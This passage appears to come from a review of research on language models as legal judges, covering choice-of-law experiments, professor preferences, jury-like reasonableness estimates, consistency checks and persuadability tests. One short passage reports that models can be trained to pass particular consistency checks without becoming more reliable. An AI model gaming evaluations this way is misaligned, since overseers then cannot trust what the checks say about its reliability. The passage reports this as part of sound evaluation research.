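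The judges' sympathy may also be weaker than it looks. The 40 per cent in the first row comes from only ten judges. Only eight of the 31 judges voted to reverse the conviction, and three of those eight wrote reasons that supported upholding it. Some of the apparent sympathy may therefore be mistakes by judges who had an hour to read a large file. GPT-4o had a different disadvantage in working from summaries, because the trial judgment and the earlier ruling were too long for it.

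Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, but the defendant's character still made no significant difference to its decisions. They then asked it to predict how 25 federal judges would vote. It predicted that 17 or 18 would uphold the conviction in every version of the case, whereas the real share ranged from 40 to 100 per cent. A model that writes a competent opinion in a case can still be poor at predicting how judges would decide it.

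### GPT-5 and a car accident

Because an appeal about war crimes is far from most judges' daily work, Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026) uses a more ordinary dispute, which Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A woman is severely injured in a car that her friend is driving. Her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life are worth $750,000. Nebraska law allows her the full amount, but Kansas law at the time of the experiment capped such damages at $250,000. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

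Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming uses a rule that courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a standard that courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where the driver and the passenger both lived at the time of the accident, because South Dakota's highest court had applied the law of the shared home state in two earlier cases. They always placed the accident in the other state, so that the rule and the standard gave opposite answers. They also varied whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic.

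Posner and Saran gave GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, the same documents and ran it 25 times on each of the eight versions. Combining the sympathetic and unsympathetic versions gives these results:

| Court and facts | Answer counted as correct | Judges who chose it | GPT-5 runs that chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming, accident in Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming, accident in Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
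| South Dakota, both lived in Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota, both lived in Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

GPT-5 was right in all 200 runs and the judges in 32 of 61 decisions, or 52 per cent. A judge who always chose Nebraska would have been right 54 per cent of the time. Sympathy for one side had no significant effect on the decisions of either GPT-5 or the judges, so this experiment did not replicate the earlier finding that judges favour people they feel sorry for.

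Posner and Saran accept that the 200 runs are more like repeated answers from one person than answers from 200 judges. The runs show that GPT-5 is reliable on this case, but they can't show how often it would be right across many different cases. The judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult, so they might have done better in a real court.

GPT-5 probably didn't get its perfect score by recalling the original study. When Posner and Saran showed it the documents and asked which academic project they came from, it failed to identify the project and several times confidently named the wrong scholar. It also described Kansas law as the documents did, although the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019.

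### Whether the judges were wrong

Most of the judges' supposed errors depend on a disputed answer key. Of the 61 judges, 48 received the South Dakota version, and they gave 26 of the 29 answers marked wrong. Under Wyoming's clearer rule, ten of 13 judges were right.

Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota law allows only one answer. Under its standard, judges consider where the injury and the careless conduct occurred, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. A shared home state is "likely" to matter most for damages, but the legal materials allow exceptions. One judge noted that the injured woman was treated in Kansas, where the accident happened and the car had been rented, and found the shared home in Nebraska trivial by comparison. That judge weighed the factors the standard lists, though a reader may disagree with the conclusion.

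Other opinions misapply the standard, which depends on where the two people lived when the accident happened. The driver moved to another state afterward, and many judges wrongly concluded that the two had no shared home. This mistake appears in 14 of the 26 South Dakota opinions that departed from the key. These judges misunderstood the standard rather than using discretion.

The judges' score depends heavily on how an evaluator marks those 26 opinions:

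| What counts as wrong in South Dakota | Judges marked right |
|---|---|
| Any departure from the law of the shared home | 32 of 61 (52%) |
| A departure that relies on the mistake about timing | 44 of 61 (72%) |
| Nothing, because the standard allows either answer | 58 of 61 (95%) |

The middle row seems the fairest, but it is still rough because it counts any departure from the expected answer as correct if it avoids the timing mistake, however weak the reasoning, and does not check opinions that reached the expected answer for mistakes. GPT-5 scores 100 per cent in every row, so it does outperform judges working alone under time pressure, but its advantage is probably closer to 30 points than to the 48 under the original key.

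Some judges may have departed from the key to avoid an unjust result. Under the key, 46 per cent should have applied Kansas law and its cap, but only 31 per cent did. In Wyoming, the two judges who avoided the cap when the rule required it both cited a public policy exception. Posner and Saran suggest that South Dakota's looser standard gave judges more room to secure full compensation for a badly injured woman. But the sample is too small to show that judges disliked the cap, and none of the 17 who wrongly avoided it in South Dakota mentioned it in their reasons. That omission isn't conclusive, because none of the judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy either.

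If judges bend the law for the sake of justice, they do it unevenly. Among the judges who heard that both people lived in Kansas, 17 would have allowed the woman $750,000 and six would have limited her to $250,000, so her compensation would depend on which judge she got. A formalist can reasonably object that this is unfair to both sides, and that a legislature that dislikes a cap can repeal it.

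Realists reply that rules produce bad results in cases nobody foresaw, and that judges improve the law by noticing when this happens. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a 2026 lecture in which Posner pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. Norton, a bankruptcy judge, quotes a stronger version from the 2025 working paper of *Judge AI*, which argued that GPT must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are also better judges than the professionals. That argument assumes that experienced judges were right to decide as they did, which is the point in dispute. Students might be worse at running a trial or assessing a witness and still be better at applying a written rule to agreed facts.

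The choice-of-law case also can't show whether a model would recognise an unforeseen case that warrants an exception to the rule. To test that, researchers would need cases in which most legal experts, whatever their philosophy, agree that a court should make an exception. A model that made exceptions only in those cases would satisfy some realists as well as formalists.

### Other models and a harder exam

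Posner and Saran repeated the car accident experiment with seven other models:

| Model | Share of runs that matched the key |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the shared home, which was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming. GPT-4o often made the same mistake about timing as the judges. It also cited Nebraska's lack of a cap in seven of the 21 opinions in which it wrongly chose Nebraska law, so it may have been biased against caps, as Posner and Saran suspect judges are.

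GPT-5 and the newer Gemini 3 Pro are both now behind the best models. Since both already get everything right in the experiment, it can't show whether later models are better. Testing that would require longer files, disputed facts or a less settled area of law.

Some tests have asked models to write a complete ruling. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the entrance exam for the Polish body that hears appeals about public contracts, and a committee marked their work. The models averaged 72 per cent for factual correctness but less than 40 per cent for legal reasoning. They named the wrong judicial panels and cited provisions that don't exist. The committee noticed that GPT-4.1's rulings could look professional to a non-expert, so a reader who judged them by style would have overrated them. GPT-4.1 was also one of the two weakest models on the car accident case, and its exam result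 is weak evidence of how well the models that have since overtaken it would do.

### What law professors prefer

Even without an answer key, experts can say which of two answers is better. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, a study of 16 contract law professors in the United States. The professors wrote and answered 40 questions of the kind students ask after class. They then compared pairs of answers without knowing whether a colleague or a language model had written them. In nearly 3,000 comparisons, they preferred the AI answer to the human one about 75 per cent of the time.

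This is good evidence that the AI answers met specialists' standards, since the professors had no reason to be easily impressed by basic contract law. The design was blind, so they also could not simply favour people or machines unless they recognised the style. According to Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat*, the AI did about as well as the best human instructor in the group, so its 75 per cent win rate means that it outperformed the typical professor, not every professor.

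A win rate also doesn't show how much better the preferred answers were. An AI whose answers were all slightly clearer than their rivals could win every comparison, while one that was far better on three questions and slightly worse on a fourth would win only 75 per cent. A student would care about the size of those differences, and especially about whether the losing answers were harmless or badly wrong.

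Scottish Legal News reports that the professors flagged 3.5 per cent of the AI answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12 per cent of their colleagues' answers. This makes it less likely that the AI answers won because good writing hid serious legal errors. But the professors could flag only problems they noticed, and their flags were about teaching. A judge has to choose a side, whereas an answer can help a student by setting out both sides and leaving the conclusion open.

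The study supports using AI as a tutor much more directly than as a judge, because explaining contract law is only part of what a judge does. The questions involved no witnesses who contradicted each other or lawyers trying to mislead the reader, and nobody lost money if the answer was wrong.

### What ordinary people call reasonable

For some legal questions, the views of ordinary people are part of the standard. A shop must clean up a spill within a reasonable time, for example, and a jury may have to decide how long that is. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 500 people and 26 language models about 25 such quantities. About half the people gave the amount they thought reasonable, and the rest gave the amount they thought ideal. Each model answered every question 20 times, with instructions to give only a number.

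The researchers conclude that the models broadly tracked human judgments. On some questions, such as how long a building project can reasonably overrun, they found no significant difference. But the full spread of answers differed significantly on 23 of the 25 questions, and some of the typical answers were far apart:

| | Median answer from people | Median answer from models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
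| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a former employer's competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues say that no typical answer was wildly different from the human one, which is hard to reconcile with a difference between 90 days and ten. They also suggest that the models may favour governments and companies. The table is consistent with this, but they didn't choose the questions to test for such a bias.

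Another possible explanation is that the models were recalling legal rules. US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order. Almost every model said that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a home, which is the minimum in many US states. If so, models lose points under this answer key for knowing the law. That is fair if the test is for models that stand in for a jury, which should reflect what the public thinks, but not if it is for models that advise tenants, which should know the rule.

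On most questions, the models also disagreed with one another much less than people did, and on landlords' notice they were almost unanimous. Replacing a jury with 12 copies of one model would remove most of the differences in view that let jurors argue about what is reasonable, even if the copies' shared answer matched the public's average.

Averages can also hide whose views a model reflects. Patel and colleagues found that the models' answers were closer to those of men, white people, people over 44 and graduates than to those of other participants, but the differences were small. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models scored 0.702 with men and 0.695 with women. The largest gap was between graduates, at 0.706, and people with less education, at 0.687. The human groups differed significantly from each other on only three of the 25 questions. The pattern is worth checking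 with a larger sample, but it isn't yet strong evidence that replacing jurors with a model would exclude the views of particular groups.

All 26 models date from 2024 or 2025. When asked for only a number, a model may rely more on a remembered figure than on considered judgment. *Not ready for the bench* (2025), which compared how models and people interpret ordinary words, found that small changes in a question can also affect the answer.

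An evaluator who uses public opinion as the answer key may reward answers that the law rejects. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) reports that models, like ordinary people, judge carelessness more by what others normally do than by weighing the costs and benefits of a precaution. Like consumers, models also rate hidden fees as more enforceable than fair. On both points, the study finds that popular reasoning departs from legal doctrine, so a model that agreed with one would be marked wrong by an evaluator who used the other.

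## Testing for contradictions when the right answer is unknown

If we grade a language model's answers against court rulings, expert readings of the law or public opinion, someone can always dispute the answer key. Fluri and colleagues avoid this by asking a model several related questions and checking whether its answers contradict each other. For example, if a forecaster gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40 per cent chance of getting through the group stage, we know that at least one of those numbers is wrong even before the tournament starts.

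### How a contradiction proves an error

A consistency check pairs a relation between questions, P, with a relation between answers, Q. If the questions satisfy P, the correct answers must satisfy Q. In a check on bail decisions, P holds when two defendants are identical except that one has a worse criminal record. Q is the rule that if the defendant with the lighter record should be in jail, so should the other.

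Suppose a model refuses to release a man who is charged with theft and has two earlier convictions. The evaluator adds a third conviction, changes nothing else, and the model releases him. Nobody knows the correct decision for either version, but there are only four possibilities:

| Correct decision with two convictions | Correct decision with three convictions | Allowed by Q? | Model's mistakes |
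|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | Yes | Jailing him with two |
| Release | Jail | Yes | Both decisions |
| Jail | Jail | Yes | Releasing him with three |
| Jail | Release | No | None |

The model made at least one mistake in every row that Q allows. The check can't show whether the model is too harsh on the man with two convictions or too lenient on the man with three, so it gives little guidance on correcting the model.

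### Two legal experiments from 2023

Fluri and colleagues ran this check on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chat model. They took 1,560 defendants from ProPublica's COMPAS data and wrote ten altered versions of each, five with a lighter record and five with a heavier one. The model contradicted itself on 78 defendants, or 5 per cent. It switched between a clear yes and a clear no for only ten of them. The other contradictions were milder and involved an answer of "undecided", such as a change from a refusal to "undecided" when the record got worse. The researchers think contradictions were rare because each description had only a few facts, which made it easy for the model to follow a simple rule.

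Their other experiment used a smaller language model, trained to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. The model agreed with the court in 82 per cent of test cases. The researchers reworded one fact in each of 500 cases and checked by hand that the meaning was the same. When they picked the fact at random, the model's answer changed only if the model had been close to undecided. When they picked the fact the model gave the most weight, half of its "no violation" findings and 7 per cent of its violation findings flipped.

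This model would have looked reliable if evaluators had checked only its accuracy or only the random test. Evaluators therefore have to look for the cases where a model is most likely to fail. Both models are long out of date, so the results are better evidence about the testing method than about current AI.

### Asking the same question twenty times

The simplest consistency check is to repeat a question word for word. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, wrote 500 questions based on US appeals in which one judge had dissented. They asked three models each question 20 times, with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. They counted a model as unstable on a question if it did not pick the same side to win every time.

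| | Unstable questions | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Claude 3.5 was much more stable than GPT-4o but no better at matching the court. The measure is strict, since one different answer out of 20 makes a question count as unstable. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it received, though its temperature can't be set to zero.

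Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who lost his job after deciding a custody dispute by tossing a coin. The comparison is a little harsh, because a legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers from the same model found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave to each argument. Still, a person who loses a case has good reason to complain if the same model would have decided it the other way a minute later.

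Later results suggest that stability depends heavily on the question. GPT-5 gave the same answer every time to each version of Posner and Saran's car accident case. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reanalyses tests in which Choi reworded legal questions thousands of times. GPT-4.1's verdict flipped on at most 3 per cent of the rewordings for two of the five questions, 2 to 9 per cent for a third, and 28 to 52 per cent for the other two. All five came from heavily contested appeals. If lawyers are evenly divided on a question, a model whose answers are also divided may represent the state of the law quite well, but a court has to give one answer. It could ask the model many times and follow the majority, which would make the result more repeatable, though the question would still be just as close.

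### When a judge should be swayed by argument

Courts hear both sides because a good argument should be able to change the result, but a case shouldn't depend on who could afford the better lawyer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how far advocacy sways AI judges. They used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had split. Four language models wrote short arguments for each side, and 20 set-ups, using the same models or others, acted as judges.

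The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each would win about half the time if the judge ignored the quality of the advocacy. The stronger advocate won between 58 and 70 per cent of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate, GPT-5.1, faced the weakest, GPT-4o, it won between 63 and just over 90 per cent of the time.

An advocate's skill may make no difference to a judge because the judge has a firm view of every case or because it decides at random, so resistance to advocacy doesn't show that a judge is good. The judge least affected by advocacy was GPT-5-nano, a small model, with its reasoning set to the minimum. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two arguments, its verdict changed 58 per cent of the time, about as often as if it had tossed a coin. When it saw only an argument against the side it had originally favoured, it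 switched sides 82 per cent of the time. The larger GPT-5.1 switched less than 20 per cent of the time in the same test, so its resistance more likely comes from having a view of the case.

A verdict should not depend on which argument the judge read first. Suttle and Lillis found that swapping the order changed between 11 and 58 per cent of verdicts, but some of those changes would have happened anyway. They also report how often each model repeated its usual answer when it saw no arguments. From those figures, two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its larger reasoning budget would disagree about 3 to 6 per cent of the time, whereas swapping the order changed 18 per cent of its verdicts. Two runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same budget would disagree about 8 to 15 per cent of the time, and swapping the order changed 11 per cent of its verdicts. Order clearly seems to matter for the Claude model,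 but it may not matter at all for Gemini.

Being swayed by an argument is clearly a fault when the original answer was right and the argument is wrong. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested models on exam questions with known answers and found that they abandoned correct answers when given plausible but mistaken arguments, more often in professional law than in mathematics.

Contested appeals have no known right answer, so whether persuasion is a fault depends on why the argument worked. A judge should change her mind if a lawyer points out a statute she had missed, but not if the lawyer only makes a familiar point in more elegant prose. Suttle and Lillis tried to separate the effects of content and style by giving some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. In all eight contests between an advocate with the summary and the same model without it, the one with the summary won more often,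 but usually by a small margin. The content of the arguments therefore made some difference, though the experiment can't show how much of the stronger advocates' success was due to style.

Two law graduates also compared the arguments and agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, which is close to chance. Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments the best, as the AI judges did, but neither rated GPT-4o's the worst. The AI judges may have been responding to something that lawyers don't value.

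Even a judge who responds only to good arguments can produce unfair results, because someone without a lawyer may lose when nobody makes the argument that would have won. An AI judge that looked for missing arguments would reduce this problem. The study did not test human judges, so we don't know whether skilled advocacy sways them less than it sways AI judges.

### The same checks on human judges

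Human judges would fail many of these checks. TRAC, a nonprofit data project, points out in *Asylum Decisions Vary Widely Across Judges and Courts* that US immigration courts that assign asylum cases at random provide a good test. TRAC's figures for the six years to August 2025 show that one San Francisco judge granted asylum in 97.1 per cent of cases and another in 4.8 per cent. If those two judges had decided the same cases at those rates, they would have disagreed on at least 92 per cent of them. Different years of service or different kinds of case may explain some of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

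Judges' standards also change over time. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) looked at 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters denied a larger share of cases at the end than at the start, with an average increase of 33 percentage points. Government policy and the applicants also changed, so this doesn't prove that the judges treated identical cases differently.

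Decisions that vary with facts irrelevant to the case are stronger evidence that individual judges are inconsistent. Chen (2018), in *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, reports that judges who have just granted asylum are one to two percentage points less likely to grant it in the next case. Chen attributes this to the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of similar results is due to end. Judges were also 3.7 points more likely to grant asylum the day after an NFL team won than the day after it lost, though this effect nearly disappeared when the applicant had a lawyer. These results show that irrelevant facts affected some decisions, but they don't identify which decisions were affected.

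The most direct check is to give several judges the same case. Appeal courts do this routinely, and Chen reports that on US federal appeal panels, a judge dissents in about 8 per cent of cases. Real disagreement is probably more common, because judges discuss a case before ruling and may not think a dissent is worth writing. Dissents are five or six percentage points more likely just before a presidential election than just after one, which is hard to explain on legal grounds.

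Judges who work alone disagree much more. In the version of the car accident experiment where federal judges split 17 to six, two judges picked at random would disagree 40 per cent of the time. GPT-5's repeated runs aren't comparable, because they show only that one model gives consistent answers. To test a judge's consistency the same way, an experimenter would have to give her the same file twice, and she would remember it.

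Differences between judges matter more to the people in a dispute than whether any one judge would decide the same case the same way twice. If a court used one model for every case, outcomes would no longer depend on which judge was assigned, but any mistake the model made would affect every case of that kind.

### Consistent judges can be wrong or unfair

A consistency check can't find the errors of a judge who jails every defendant, because her decision stays the same whatever an evaluator adds to the file. Real judges can come close to this. TRAC reports that a judge in Houston denied all 105 of his asylum cases. All 105 may have been weak, but a consistency check can't show whether they were. Comparing judges with each other has the same problem. In June 2026, immigration judges across the country denied 94 per cent of asylum cases, and at that rate they can't disagree often, even if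 many of the denials are wrong.

The Public Safety Assessment would also pass the bail check perfectly, because a worse record can never lower its scores, but its AUC was as low as 0.58 in the New Mexico study. Similarly, the model of New York's judges left out their exceptions, so it would look more consistent than the judges even if those exceptions had been wise.

A judge who jailed every Black defendant and released every white one would also pass, because adding a crime doesn't change the defendant's race and so wouldn't change the decision. An evaluator could catch this by changing only the defendant's race, but would have to think to run that test. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) found that adding randomness to models' decisions made them less consistent but may have reduced their bias, so making decisions more consistent may not make them fairer.

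Developers could also train a model to pass particular checks without making it more reliable in general. In forecasting experiments, Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question before answering. Large contradictions between an event and its opposite fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent of questions, but large contradictions between rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. The rise amounts to about five questions and could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the improvement carried over to rewordings.

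A judge who jails everyone will pass a test that only makes irrelevant changes to a case. One way to catch this is to include changes that ought to alter the result. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of change on Chinese criminal cases. Some should make no difference, such as adding an irrelevant expert opinion or a statute that doesn't apply. Others should change the result, such as making a deliberate act accidental or adding facts that establish self-defence.

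GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 out of 1 for changing its answer when a relevant fact changed. It did much worse when the researchers added deliberately misleading material that should have made no difference, keeping exactly the same list of applicable statutes only 6 per cent of the time. That is a demanding standard, because adding or dropping a single statute counts as a change. The researchers also built LexGuard, in which GPT-5.2 proposes facts and statutes and a logic program checks whether each statute's conditions are met. LexGuard scored 0.84 on the first test and kept the same list of statutes 26 per cent of the time on the second.

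These paired tests are much harder for a bad judge to pass, but they lose part of the method's appeal because they require a partial answer key. Someone has to decide which facts should change the result, which is easy for self-defence but much harder for a standard like "most significant relationship", where lawyers disagree about which facts matter. The researchers acknowledge that LexGuard handles only statutes and can't fully capture deliberately vague legal language.

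### When a contradiction may be correct

A violation proves an error only if Q has no exceptions, and legal rules often have them. Suppose the crime added to a defendant's record is a drug offence that makes him eligible for a treatment programme. A judge might reasonably release him into treatment but jail him if the offence were not on his record, and Q rules out that pair of decisions. Fluri and colleagues gave their model only a few basic facts about each defendant, so such exceptions could rarely have explained its answers. They would be a bigger concern in a test that used whole case files.

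The wording of the question matters too. Fluri and colleagues asked whether to release each defendant, not whether he would reoffend, because an extra crime might conceivably lower someone's risk of reoffending. They considered it clearly unfair for an extra crime to help a defendant get bail.

A deeper difficulty is that Q, which describes how correct answers must be related, assumes that each question has only one. The law may allow more than one result, as it did when Loomis was sentenced to eleven years. A model that proposed ten years on one run and twelve on the next would therefore not necessarily have made a legal error. But it would be treating identical cases differently, and that arbitrariness is a good reason not to let it pass sentence, even if both sentences were legally acceptable.

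### Systems better than their examiners

Fluri and colleagues developed their method mainly for machines that are better than people at a task, and their clearest example is chess. Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any human, so no human expert can reliably judge whether its evaluation of a difficult position is right. But even a beginner can see that the evaluation should stay the same when a position without pawns or castling is rotated or mirrored.

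The researchers tried this on 200,000 positions, which Leela evaluates on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The evaluation changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6 per cent of positions and by more than 0.5 in about 180 of them. Letting Leela search eight times as many moves before each decision reduced failures across their chess checks by a factor of only three to seven. A search designed to find contradictions found up to nine times more large contradictions than random sampling did.

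Leela is superhuman despite these mistakes, so a contradiction shows that a system is fallible but doesn't refute a claim that it is better than people. To test that claim for a legal model, an evaluator would have to run the same checks on judges. The asylum figures suggest that many judges would do badly.

Leela's wins show that it is strong at chess, even if nobody can check its individual moves. A legal model could be better than every judge but have no comparable record to prove it. Consistency checks would then be most useful for deciding when not to rely on the model. Before accepting a ruling, a court could rerun the model with the facts reworded, the arguments reordered and irrelevant details added, then send the case to a human judge if the ruling changed.

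This safeguard would catch fewer mistakes as models became more consistent. The remaining contradictions would be harder to find, and Fluri and colleagues warn that finding none doesn't mean there are none. Some errors would produce no contradiction. A model that had learned a misreading of a statute repeated in thousands of old rulings would apply it however the court worded the question.
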